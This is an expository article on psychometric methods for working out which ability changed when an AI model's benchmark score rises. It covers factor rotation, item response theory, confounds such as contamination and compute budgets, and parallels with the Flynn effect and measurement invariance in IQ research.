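# Identifying which ability changed when an AI model's overall score moves

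## Why a rise in an average score does not say which ability rose

Developers, buyers and regulators compare artificial intelligence (AI) models largely by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), one of the most widely used, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. This is an aggregate score, one number that combines results from many items. Public leaderboards often average the scores from several benchmarks into a single figure.

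Readers tend to treat such figures as measures of ability. An ability is an unobserved property of a model that helps explain its success on a set of tasks. Kearns (2025) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities, so that a good score on mathematics problems counts as a capacity for mathematical reasoning. Social scientists, by contrast, call the unobserved property a construct and treat every test score as an imperfect indicator of it.

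Knowing which ability rose matters most when a decision depends on one ability. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator says a model needs stronger safeguards. Thresholds usually concern a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon or, in one of Anthropic's 2026 assessments of its model Claude Mythos Preview, the automation of AI research. The European Union's AI Act uses a broader test. Under Article 51, which Kearns quotes, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and benchmarks are among the tools for judging whether it does. An average over law, history, medicine and mathematics could rise by ten points without any change in the ability a threshold concerns, and that ability could rise sharply with little change in the average.

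Using a rise in a score to infer which ability rose is an identification problem. Data identify an explanation when, together with stated assumptions, they rule out all others. If two explanations predict exactly the same scores, more scores of the same kind cannot distinguish between them, and the analyst needs a different measurement or an additional assumption.

### Two tests and two abilities

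Suppose that success on a test depends on recall and on reasoning. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which sorts benchmark questions by skill, has a sample question for each: naming the capital of France takes knowledge, while dividing 12 apples equally among 4 people takes reasoning. Test A draws on the two equally, and a new model scores 10 points higher on it than its predecessor. With R for the change in recall and S for the change in reasoning,

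0.5R + 0.5S = 10.

This equation holds if recall alone rises 20 points, if reasoning alone rises 20 points, if both rise 10 points, or if recall rises 30 points and reasoning falls 10. It has two unknowns, so it can't determine either one, and repeating test A with more questions would only make the figure of 10 more precise.

A second test with a different mixture supplies a second equation. Test B depends on recall for 80% and on reasoning for 20%, and the new model gains 16 points on it:

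0.8R + 0.2S = 16.

The first equation implies that S = 20 − R. Substituting this into the second gives 0.6R = 12, so given the weights, the only possible explanation is that recall rose by 20 points and reasoning did not change.

However, the weights came from a judgement about what the questions in test B require, not from observation. If the true mixture were 60/40, the same two scores would imply that recall rose by 40 points and reasoning fell by 20.

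| Assumed mixture of test B (recall/reasoning) | Implied change in recall | Implied change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | +17.5 | +2.5 |
| 80/20 | +20 | 0 |
| 70/30 | +25 | −5 |
| 60/40 | +40 | −20 |

The answers diverge faster as test B's mixture gets closer to test A's. If test B were also 50/50, the two tests would measure the same thing, and gains of 10 and 16 would contradict each other. The effect of measurement error grows in the same way. If test B's true gain were 15 instead of 16, the estimate for recall would move by 1.7 points under the 80/20 mixture and by 5 points under the 60/40 mixture. A second test is therefore more useful the more its mixture differs from the first test's and the better the evidence for what that mixture is.

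MMLU weights subjects unevenly. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weights models, using the MMLU designers' own subject categories. Questions outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) make up 77.55% of the test. A gain of 13 points on the non-STEM questions alone therefore raises the total by 10 points, while the same rise from STEM questions alone would require a gain of about 45 points. As a result, rankings by total score followed non-STEM accuracy more closely than STEM accuracy. A buyer who chose the top 50 models by total score for reasoning-heavy work would miss roughly 22% of the models suited to it.

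The share of each kind of question in MMLU can be counted, but what those questions measure is still an assumption. Paquin and Jain treat STEM questions as generally requiring more reasoning, but concede that the division is imperfect, because college biology requires a lot of recall, and formal logic, which MMLU classifies outside STEM, requires inference. A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to what it measures. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) found that, in the model it examined, performance on LogiQA, a logical reasoning benchmark, depended most on temporal and commonsense causal reasoning and only modestly on deduction.

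### Factors and the rotation problem

Since the weights are seldom known, researchers often estimate weights and abilities together from the scores of many models. Factor analysis is the classic method. It looks for a small number of statistical dimensions, or factors, that account for the way scores rise and fall together across models. Its simplest form, which Kearns sets out for language models, is

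x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one model's scores on p benchmarks, and f is the list of that model's values on k factors, where k is smaller than p. L is a table with p rows and k columns. Each entry is a loading, which measures how strongly one benchmark's score depends on one factor. The last term, e, is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain, such as the effect of a badly worded question or random variation. In the two-test example, the rows of L are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2), and the change in f is 20 for recall and 0 for reasoning.

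The trouble is that L and f enter only as a product. Let G be any rotation of the axes and G⁻¹ the rotation that undoes it. Doing one and then the other changes nothing, so the pair fits between loadings and factors without disturbing a single score:

Lf = L(GG⁻¹)f = (LG)(G⁻¹f).

The table LG is a new set of loadings, and G⁻¹f is a new set of factor values. Together they fit the data exactly as well as the old ones, which is called the rotation problem. The usual assumption that factors are uncorrelated and have equal spread does not remove the problem, because rotated factors have those properties too.

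In the two-test example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to about (0.71, 0) for test A and (0.71, −0.42) for test B. The factor changes become +14.1 and −14.1, which still produce score changes of 10 on test A and 16 on test B. The first factor now combines recall and reasoning in equal parts, and the second is the surplus of reasoning over recall. An analyst using the original axes would report that recall rose and reasoning did not change, while a colleague using the rotated axes would report that general ability rose and a second factor fell. No score on either test could show which analyst had chosen the better axes.

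In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Different loadings gave the same likelihood when the abilities were adjusted to match. A common remedy is to require the columns of the loading table to be at right angles to one another. This narrows the set of possible loadings, but they note that it does not usually produce dimensions that anyone can interpret. They prefer anchor benchmarks. For each ability, the researcher uses domain knowledge or earlier exploratory work to choose benchmarks that are assumed to measure only that ability. If an anchor in fact draws on two abilities, the 60/40 error recurs and affects every estimate that depends on that anchor.

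### Item response theory

A percentage correct treats an easy question and a hard one alike. Item response theory (IRT), a family of models from educational testing, estimates the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of items together. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, write as

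P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance of a correct answer is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, 0.73 when ability is one unit higher, and 0.88 when it is two units higher.

Equal gains in score can reflect unequal gains in ability. On a test whose items are all equally difficult, going from 50% to 60% requires a rise in θ of about 0.4, while going from 85% to 95% requires about 1.2. An average also doesn't show which items a model answered correctly. Cong and colleagues had 17 open-weight models grade school students' short answers and found that models with similar overall performance differed substantially in how steeply their accuracy fell as the answers became harder to grade.

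The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of success changes with ability. A test-taker one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds with probability 0.73 when a = 1 and 0.88 when a = 2. An item whose a is close to zero hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) apply this model to MMLU in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, with a further constant of 1.702 that only rescales a. They also point out that the scale of θ has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. The analyst therefore has to choose an origin and a unit arbitrarily. Comparing two versions of a model also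 requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to ability in the same way for both.

When items draw on several abilities, θ becomes a list. The form in Suzuki (2026), in *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models*, written out for two abilities, is

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b).

θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and the discriminations a₁ and a₂ describe how strongly the item depends on each, like loadings in factor analysis. A larger b again makes the item harder, but b is now outside the multiplication and is no longer a point on an ability scale. The rotation problem applies here too, since Suzuki assumes that abilities follow a standard normal distribution and shows that rotating the abilities and discriminations together does not change the probability of any pattern of answers. With k abilities, there are k(k − 1)/2 independent ways to rotate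 the axes, or one for two abilities and six for four.

Even after the rotations are removed, the answers may not determine the item parameters. Suzuki describes a three-item test in which only the first item depends on ability and every difficulty is zero. Each of the eight possible patterns of answers then has probability 1/8, whatever the first item's discrimination, so no amount of data would reveal that discrimination. In general, for tests in which each item draws on at most one ability, this remaining ambiguity disappears if and only if at least three items correspond to each ability. The result concerns small changes in the item parameters, but it still means that two questions about an ability are too few, however many models answer them.

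Assuming in advance which items measure which ability can fix the axes. Paquin and Jain let every MMLU item load on only one dimension, STEM or non-STEM, following its designers' classification. This model predicted held-out answers better than a one-dimensional model did, so the two abilities are statistically distinct. However, they correlate at 0.965 across models, so only about 7% of the variation in one is independent of the other (1 − 0.965²). Models that do well on one kind of question nearly always do well on the other, so the evidence for telling the abilities apart comes from small departures from a common trend. A correlation across a thousand models also does not show which ability changed between two versions of one model, because a change in training may have affected only one.

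A skill map, a table that states in advance which skills each item requires, does the same thing in finer detail. *SkillEval* (2026) compared a method that uses a skill map with IRTNet, a neural version of IRT whose dimensions are not fixed in advance. IRTNet's ability estimates had a correlation of about zero between repeated training runs. Rotating one run's estimates to best match another's raised the correlation only to between 0.10 and 0.43, so rotation explained only part of the instability.

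### Abilities that can stand in for each other, and abilities that a task needs together

All the formulas so far add abilities up. Addition implies that strength in one can make up for weakness in another, and psychometricians call such models compensatory. A question that a test-taker can either remember or work out fits the description. Many tasks do not. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, take the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which defeats a pupil who understands equations but not fractions, and equally one who understands fractions but not equations. For such tasks a noncompensatory model multiplies separate chances of success:

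P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the item's difficulties on the two abilities.

When success rates multiply, the effect of an improvement on the overall score depends on which ability improved. If a model succeeds at the recall part of a task 90% of the time and at the reasoning part 20% of the time, its overall success rate is 18%. Raising recall by 10 points would add 2 points to the overall rate, while raising reasoning by 10 points would add 9. The score on a benchmark made of such tasks can therefore stay nearly flat for a long time while one ability improves, then rise sharply when the weaker one starts to improve.

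Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave 1,040 planning problems of eight types to eleven open models of up to 27 billion parameters, which answered directly, reasoned step by step, or searched with the help of scratch files. A statistical model that multiplied two abilities scored best on two standard criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters, and it predicted 86.1% of held-out results. A model with one ability predicted 84.7%, as did a model that added two abilities together. The gap is modest, but it suggests that the improvement came from multiplying the abilities rather than just from having a second one. The first ability, judging whether an action is possible and what it would change, rose with model size and with step-by-step reasoning. The second, working out which states are reachable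 at all, stayed almost flat. An average over the eight problem types would have made this look like general progress in planning.

Choosing the wrong statistical model distorts the ability estimates. Tamano and colleagues fitted the additive model to data generated by a multiplicative one. It underestimated test-takers who were strong in one skill and weak in the other, chiefly in their stronger skill, and slightly overestimated those who were near average in both. An update that improves only one of two abilities a task requires produces the same uneven profile, which the additive model underestimates. Testing each skill separately introduces a different error. *STaD* (2026), a study of how language models combine skills, found that such tests systematically overestimated competence. Skills such as arithmetic on durations seemed fairly reliable when tested alone but were frequent points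 of failure in longer problems.

Credit for a gain is also harder to divide when a task needs more than one ability. Suppose a task needs two, and the chance of success on each rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Overall success rises from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, a gain of 0.39. If an analyst counts the first ability's improvement first, overall success rises to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the first ability is credited with 0.15 and the second with the remaining 0.24. Reversing the order reverses the credits. Both abilities improved equally, but the one counted second gets more credit because its improvement is multiplied by 0.8 instead of 0.5.

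Economists and bank analysts face the same problem. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) observes that when inputs combine non-linearly, their separate contributions often depend on the order in which they are removed and may not add up to the whole. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. It averages each input's contribution over every possible order, and the averages always sum to the full change, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains for financial forecasts. With two abilities there are two orders, and each ability receives (0.15 + 0.24)/2 = 0.195. With five abilities there would be 120 orders.

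The Shapley value divides a gain fairly between changes the analyst already knows about, but it cannot discover those changes. Someone who saw only the move from 0.25 to 0.64 could explain it equally well by one ability reaching 0.64 and the other reaching 1.0. However, if overall success is assumed to be the product of the two abilities, and both began at 0.5, improving only one could never raise it above 0.5, so a rate of 0.64 shows that both rose. An assumption about how abilities combine can therefore provide some of the information that would otherwise require a second test.

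### Gains without a new ability

Every calculation above took for granted that a higher score reflects some higher ability. There are several other ways for a score to rise.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If a model used to answer half of a benchmark's questions correctly, and it now answers the leaked fifth of them from memory, its score rises from 50 to 60 percent even though it does no better on fresh questions. Kearns lists contamination among the main reasons for distrusting benchmarks, along with selective reporting and wrong answer keys, and notes that just paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift performance drastically.

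Practice with the format is a subtler cause. Automatic graders often require answers in a set format and give no marks for those they cannot read. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) describes training models to predict their own behaviour, with a reward of up to 1.0 for being right and a bonus of 0.5 for any readable answer in the expected format. Such training can improve both format and accuracy, and the score is the share of readable answers multiplied by their accuracy. Suppose the share of readable answers rises from 60% to 90%, and their accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The score then rises from 30% to 54%. Under the Shapley rule, 16.5 of the 24 points come from format and 7.5 from accuracy.

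Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and light training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured part of its effect at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models with far larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, added 11.7 points on average, with wide differences between models. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose 11.9 points when the budget went from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark that already had a generous budget, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points. The models did not change,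 so these gains reveal ability that a smaller budget had hidden. That ability matters when evaluators are judging whether a model is dangerous, and when they compare two models, they can mistake a difference in budget for a difference in ability.

A score can also move because the grading changed. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model if any of its submissions was correct. In the runs where models received no feedback, counting only the first or the last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks but did not affect SWE-Bench Pro. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU records from two public evaluations, one that recorded the probability a model gave to the right option and one that recorded only right or wrong, and found systematic shifts in estimated ability between the two procedures. A test can also become easier for one model while the scoring rule stays fixed. Zeng and colleagues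 asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. A model whose answers change in only 5% of cases can score 95% by always replying "no". Training that made a model's answers change less often would therefore raise its raw score without improving its self-knowledge, so they subtract the score of a simple guessing rule.

An average score can also rise by chance. On a test of 100 independent questions, the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such models on separate sets of questions has a standard error of about 7. A 10-point rise could therefore easily be luck, though on 1,000 questions it would be more than four standard errors. The FrontierMath set in the study by McFadyen and colleagues had 12 problems, so solving one problem on every attempt added 8.3 points to the score. When they compared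 model generations, they counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent attempts had succeeded, which guards against a single lucky solution.

Evaluators can check several of these explanations by ablation, which means removing or disabling one component of a model, its input or a test to see how the score changes. McFadyen and colleagues tested their own procedure this way by comparing runs in which a model was told whether each submission was correct with runs in which it was not. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. More than half of the gain therefore depended on feedback that a user with an unanswered question would not have.

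An ablation of this kind shows what a gain depended on, but not which ability the extra correct answers drew on. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also addresses only the cause. It divides the growth of scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, among larger scale, technical progress shared by all companies, advantages particular to one company, and features of individual models. None of these is an ability, so even a complete division among them would be compatible with a rise in recall, in reasoning or in both. Likewise, proof that reasoning rose would not show whether a bigger model, better training data or more time to think had raised it.

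Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on which ability rose, because the safeguards depend on what the model can now do. The cause of the rise matters more for prediction. If the gain came from a larger token budget, anyone who can pay for the tokens can get it, including users of models already on the market. If it came from a new training method, it will usually be available only in the next model.

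## Rising IQ scores and the test for a changed yardstick

Average scores on intelligence tests rose for most of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who gave the first systematic account of it across countries in the 1980s. The rise is hard to interpret for the same reason as a rising benchmark average. General intelligence might have increased, or people might have improved at skills that matter only for certain parts of the tests.

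*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost 4 million people from 1909 to 2013. IQ scales set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. Full-scale IQ, the score for a whole battery of subtests, rose by 0.28 points a year, or about two standard deviations over the century. Scores on tests of fluid intelligence, which require reasoning but almost no prior knowledge, rose by 0.41 points a year. Scores rose by 0.30 points a year on spatial tests and 0.21 on tests of crystallized intelligence, which depend on knowledge. The gains later slowed, and crystallized scores hardly moved between 1987 and 2011.

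The differences within a single battery are larger. Flynn, in *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, a published lecture, broke down the American gains on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children between 1947 and 2002. These are some of the ten subtests, on the IQ scale:

| Subtest | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Explaining how two things are alike | 23.9 |
| Picture Arrangement | Ordering pictures to tell a story | 21.5 (partly estimated) |
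| Block Design | Arranging blocks to match a pattern | 15.9 |
| Vocabulary | Defining words | 4.4 |
| Arithmetic | Solving number problems | 2.3 |
| Information | Answering general knowledge questions | 2.2 |
| Full-scale IQ | All ten subtests | 17.6 |

The full-scale gain exceeds the 12.8-point average gain on the ten subtests because IQ points express each score relative to its own spread across people. Few people are far above average on all ten subtests at once, so totals vary less than they would if every subtest ranked people identically. The same shift therefore equals more IQ points when measured against this narrower spread.

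People who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others, and factor analysts represent this tendency by a general factor, g. Similarities, Vocabulary, Arithmetic and Information all load heavily on g and also share a verbal factor. If a rise in those factors had produced the gains, scores on the four subtests should have risen by similar amounts. Instead, Similarities rose by 24 points and the others by 2 to 4.

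### Same factors, same loadings, same intercepts

To check whether a test still relates to ability in the same way, psychologists add one term to the factor model:

x = τ + λf + e.

Here x is a person's score on one subtest, λ is that subtest's loading, and f and e have the same meanings as before. The new term τ is the intercept, which is the expected score of someone whose f is zero. Measurement invariance requires that people with the same f have the same distribution of scores, regardless of generation. In multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, analysts fit the model to both generations together and constrain more and more of its parameters to be equal across generations. Each constraint can only worsen the fit, and analysts reject it if the fit worsens by more than chance would explain.

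The weakest requirement is that the same subtests belong to the same factors in both generations. A test that meets this requirement has a similar structure in each generation, but the units of the factor may differ, so meeting it is not enough to justify comparing scores.

Equal loadings mean that an extra unit of f adds the same number of points to a subtest in both generations. An analyst can then compare differences between people, for example to see whether the gap between strong and weak pupils has widened. Averages are still not comparable, because a subtest may have become easier for everyone.

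Once the intercepts are equal too, a difference between the generations' average scores reflects a difference in the factor. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, add that full invariance requires equal residual variances. The residual variance is the spread of e, so this condition means that scores vary equally widely around their expected values in both generations.

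Suppose that three subtests have loadings of 4, 3 and 2 on one factor, and that each has an intercept of 50. In the older generation the average f is zero, so the average score is 50 on every subtest. The younger generation's gains could arise in several ways:

| What changed | Subtest A (loading 4) | Subtest B (loading 3) | Subtest C (loading 2) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor rose by 1 | +4 | +3 | +2 | +3 |
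| Intercept of C rose by 9 | 0 | 0 | +9 | +3 |
| Both | +4 | +3 | +11 | +6 |

The average gain is 3 points whether the factor rose or only the intercept of C did, but the pattern across subtests differs. A rise in the factor lifts each subtest in proportion to its loading. When only the intercept rises, scores on A and B stay the same, and C becomes easier for people at every level of f, perhaps because schools started teaching the kind of puzzle it contains. Everyone gains the same 9 points on C, so the correlations between subtests and the loadings do not change. An analyst who checked only the loadings would wrongly conclude that C was unbiased.

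Many researchers have stopped at that point. Wicherts and Dolan cite a survey of 110 invariance studies from psychology journals in 2005, of which only 27 tested the intercepts. They also reanalysed a study of the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children. The original researchers had found equal loadings for immigrant and majority children and reported little bias, but they had not compared the intercepts. When Wicherts and Dolan did so, they found severe bias.

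Even a complete set of tests leaves more than one possible explanation. In the last row of the table, the simplest is that the factor rose by 1 and the intercept of C by 9. But the same averages would result if the intercept of C had stayed fixed, the factor had risen by 5.5, and the intercepts of A and B had fallen by 18 and 13.5. Analysts usually prefer the explanation with fewer shifts, which means assuming that most subtests are stable. No such analysis can distinguish rises of 4, 3 and 2 in the intercepts of A, B and C from a rise of 1 in the factor, because the gains would be identical.

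### Which constraint failed for IQ

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this method to the Flynn effect. They analysed new Dutch data from the Wechsler test for adults (1967 to 1999), the Differential Aptitude Test (1984 to 1995) and the RAKIT (1982 to 1993), and reanalysed published results from Estonia and Denmark. They compared multi-group models and rejected measurement invariance between generations. Some subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that people with the same f scored higher or lower by a constant amount depending on their generation. The constraint of equal intercepts therefore failed, so a rise in the common factors could not by itself account for the gains.

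The gains may still be real. An intercept may shift because people have become used to a test's format or because they have improved at something that only one subtest measures. Wicherts and Dolan give the example of the Information subtest, whose intercept was higher for men than for women in Spain and the Netherlands. Other studies had found a similar difference in general knowledge. The difference in intercepts is a bias if the tester wants to measure broad verbal ability, but it may reflect a real difference if the tester wants to measure general knowledge.

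Flynn also rejected the idea that gains must be artefacts if they don't follow the factor loadings. He argued that familiarity with tests should add a few points at first, with quickly diminishing returns after that. But American gains had been steady since at least 1932, before testing was common, and they continued after testing became less popular. Outdated questions would tend to hide gains, because researchers measure gains by giving the same people an older test and a newer one.

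*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found that a figural reasoning test met the strict standard across three groups of students. Scores fell by about 5 IQ points a decade, and because the constraints held, the researchers could treat this as a real loss of ability rather than a change in how the questions worked. They tested the questions within only one subtest, so the loss they identified is in figural reasoning, and g may or may not have fallen with it.

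### Whether gains follow the general factor

A simpler method, associated with the psychologist Arthur Jensen, is to correlate the subtests' g loadings with their gains. If g drove the gains, the correlation should be positive. *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands*, by te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, found small to modest negative correlations in two Dutch test batteries. Their meta-analysis, *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), combined 11 results from five papers, covering 16,663 people, and estimated the correlation at −0.38, meaning that gains tended to be larger on subtests less related to g. Jensen had called IQ gains "hollow" because they did not correlate positively with g loadings.

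Te Nijenhuis then tested that inference with Flynn. *The g beyond Spearman's g* (Flynn, te Nijenhuis and Metzen, 2014) applied Jensen's method to conditions that cause substantial cognitive deficits: iodine deficiency, prenatal cocaine exposure, fetal alcohol syndrome and traumatic brain injury. The correlations between g loadings and the size of the deficits ranged from −0.23 to +0.12 and averaged zero. Several samples were small, but the brain injury data covered 629 people. If real deficits are not larger on tests with higher g loadings, the lack of a positive correlation is poor evidence that a gain in scores is not real.

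The method also cannot replace a test of invariance. *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores* (Wicherts, 2016) shows this for data on single questions. A similar problem appears in the last row of the three-subtest example, where the factor rose by one unit but the correlation between loadings and gains is −0.80, because a single shifted intercept outweighs the rest. A negative correlation is therefore compatible with a rise in g, although it does count against the idea that g explains all or most of the gains.

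### Differences between people and changes over time

Flynn explained the mismatch between loadings and gains with an analogy to the decathlon. At any one time, good athletes beat average ones in most events, so a factor analysis would find a general athletic factor on which the 100 metres, the hurdles and the high jump all load heavily. Suppose young people then become obsessed with sprinting. Over 30 years, performance might rise by one standard deviation in the 100 metres, by half of one in the hurdles and not at all in the high jump. A new factor analysis would still find the general factor, because the best athletes would still be ahead in every event.

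A correlation depends only on how far each person is from the group's average. If everyone runs faster by the same amount, the average changes but each person's distance from it stays the same, so correlations within one generation cannot show how its averages differ from the next generation's. Measurement invariance connects the two by requiring that differences in averages between generations come from the same factors that explain differences between individuals.

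Changes within one person can differ from both. Let a person's score on a subtest be x = m + d, where m is the person's long-run average and d is the departure from it on a given day. If m and d are unrelated and the departures behave alike in everyone, the covariance of two subtests across people on one day is

Cov(x₁, x₂) = Cov(m₁, m₂) + Cov(d₁, d₂).

For one person followed over many days, m is constant and only the last term remains. Suppose the first term is 80 and the second is −10. Across people the covariance is +70, while within each person it is −10. This could happen with reading and mathematics if diligent pupils do more of both, but each hour a pupil spends on reading leaves an hour less for mathematics. The structure across people is guaranteed to match the structure within a person only if everyone follows the same statistical process and that process does not drift over time,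 a condition called ergodicity. Learning violates this condition because it changes a pupil's ability over time.

Confusing the two kinds of structure can mislead teachers as well as psychologists. Scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test, correlate with scores in arithmetic. According to Flynn, American schools had been teaching young children Raven's-type problems since 1991, hoping to improve their mathematics. But skill at Raven's evidently did not carry over to arithmetic. Flynn's conservative estimate of American gains on Raven's, in Scientific American's *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, was five points a decade, while scores on the Arithmetic subtest had barely changed in half a century.

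Abilities may also be becoming less strongly correlated across people. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) compared German-speaking samples from 2005 and 2024, totalling 1,267 people, on six subscales that had passed invariance tests. Scores rose on every subscale, by 0.18 to 1.24 standard deviations, but the share of variation explained by a single general factor fell by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points. One possible reason is that people have become more specialised, in which case a total score describes an individual's abilities less well than it used to. However, *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found no meaningful change in the strength of the general factor among 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers between 1992 and 2016, though scores rose on most subtests. That group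 is small and highly selected, so it may not reflect the wider population.

Larger surveys often lack the data for a full test. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* covered 128,610 older adults in 22 countries and found gains equivalent to 0.9 to 4.0 IQ points a decade between 2005 and 2022. The researchers could test invariance for only one measure, in which people repeatedly subtract seven from 100. For recall, verbal fluency and a second set of number problems, they had to use raw scores. They note that unexamined changes in how individual questions work have distorted earlier estimates, sometimes enough to reverse the estimated trend.

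### Language models as test-takers

The same method can check whether a test written for people measures the same thing in language models. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with human tests, uses personality questionnaires as an example. If invariance between people and models fails, either the questionnaire is flawed or personality, if models have one at all, works differently in them. A model's extraversion score would then not be comparable with a person's.

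*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether the factors found in human personality also appear in language models' answers. None of the human personality models acceptably fitted any set of language-model answers. Comparing loadings or intercepts requires a factor model that fits each group, so the researchers could not make those comparisons. They left comparisons between families of language models, such as Llama and GPT, to future work. Their result concerns personality and does not show that ability tests fail in the same way.

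Testing invariance between generations of models requires comparing populations, such as all the open models released in one year with those released two years later, because estimating loadings takes many test-takers and a new release is only one. Contamination that affected one benchmark could then appear as a shifted intercept, because newer models would score higher on it than their other results predicted. It could also lower the loading, since leaked answers help weak models more than models that could already solve the questions. But if leaks raised every benchmark in proportion to its loading, the newer models would appear to have gained general ability, and the test would not reveal the error.

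## Factor analyses of public leaderboards

Public leaderboards provide the data that factor analysis needs, a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. Since 2023, researchers have used such tables to estimate how many abilities underlie language models' performance. Their estimates range from one dominant ability to eight separate ones, although the studies share many tests.

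### From three abilities to eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large suite of language tests. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and are now of historical interest. The researchers had no theory of how the models' abilities might be organised, so they used exploratory factor analysis, in which the data determine all the loadings. They extracted three factors and named them after the tasks with the highest loadings: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. Together they explained 82% of the variance in scores. However, the comparative fit index was only 0.70, when it should be at least 0.90 and a perfect fit is 1. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, produced the same three factors.

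Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a theory of human intelligence to assign 12 tests to four abilities (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing) and to predict that a general ability would underlie all four. For the version published in 2024, they took 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

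Ilić and Gignac ran a confirmatory analysis, in which the researcher decides in advance which tests load on which factor. Their predicted structure failed because the solution contained negative variances, which are impossible. The correlations between tests suggest why. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, correlated at only 0.45 with a set of elementary mathematics questions, although they had assigned both to fluid reasoning. It correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, which they had assigned to reading and writing.

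They then tried models with one and two factors, which also fitted poorly. They settled on a general factor for all 12 tests plus a second factor for knowledge and reading, but had to let three pairs of tests share variance outside both factors to get an acceptable fit. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Because they chose this structure after others had failed on the same data, its good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted the structure in advance.

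*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors: general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialist knowledge, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. Language models generated the names from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. Some of the names are weakly supported. The strongest loading on social and ethical judgement is 0.38, for a task about toxic comments, so the factor explains only about 14% of the variance in that task (0.38²).

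Several benchmarks appear in both the 2023 and the 2025 study, with these main loadings:

| Benchmark | Burnell and colleagues | Maimon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| XSum (summarising news articles) | Comprehension (0.91) | Long-document comprehension (0.86) |
| HellaSwag | Comprehension (0.88) | General language understanding (0.79) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | Reasoning (0.96) | Specialist knowledge (0.46), precision (0.39) |
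| BBQ (social bias) | Reasoning (1.01) | Entailment and bias (0.73) |
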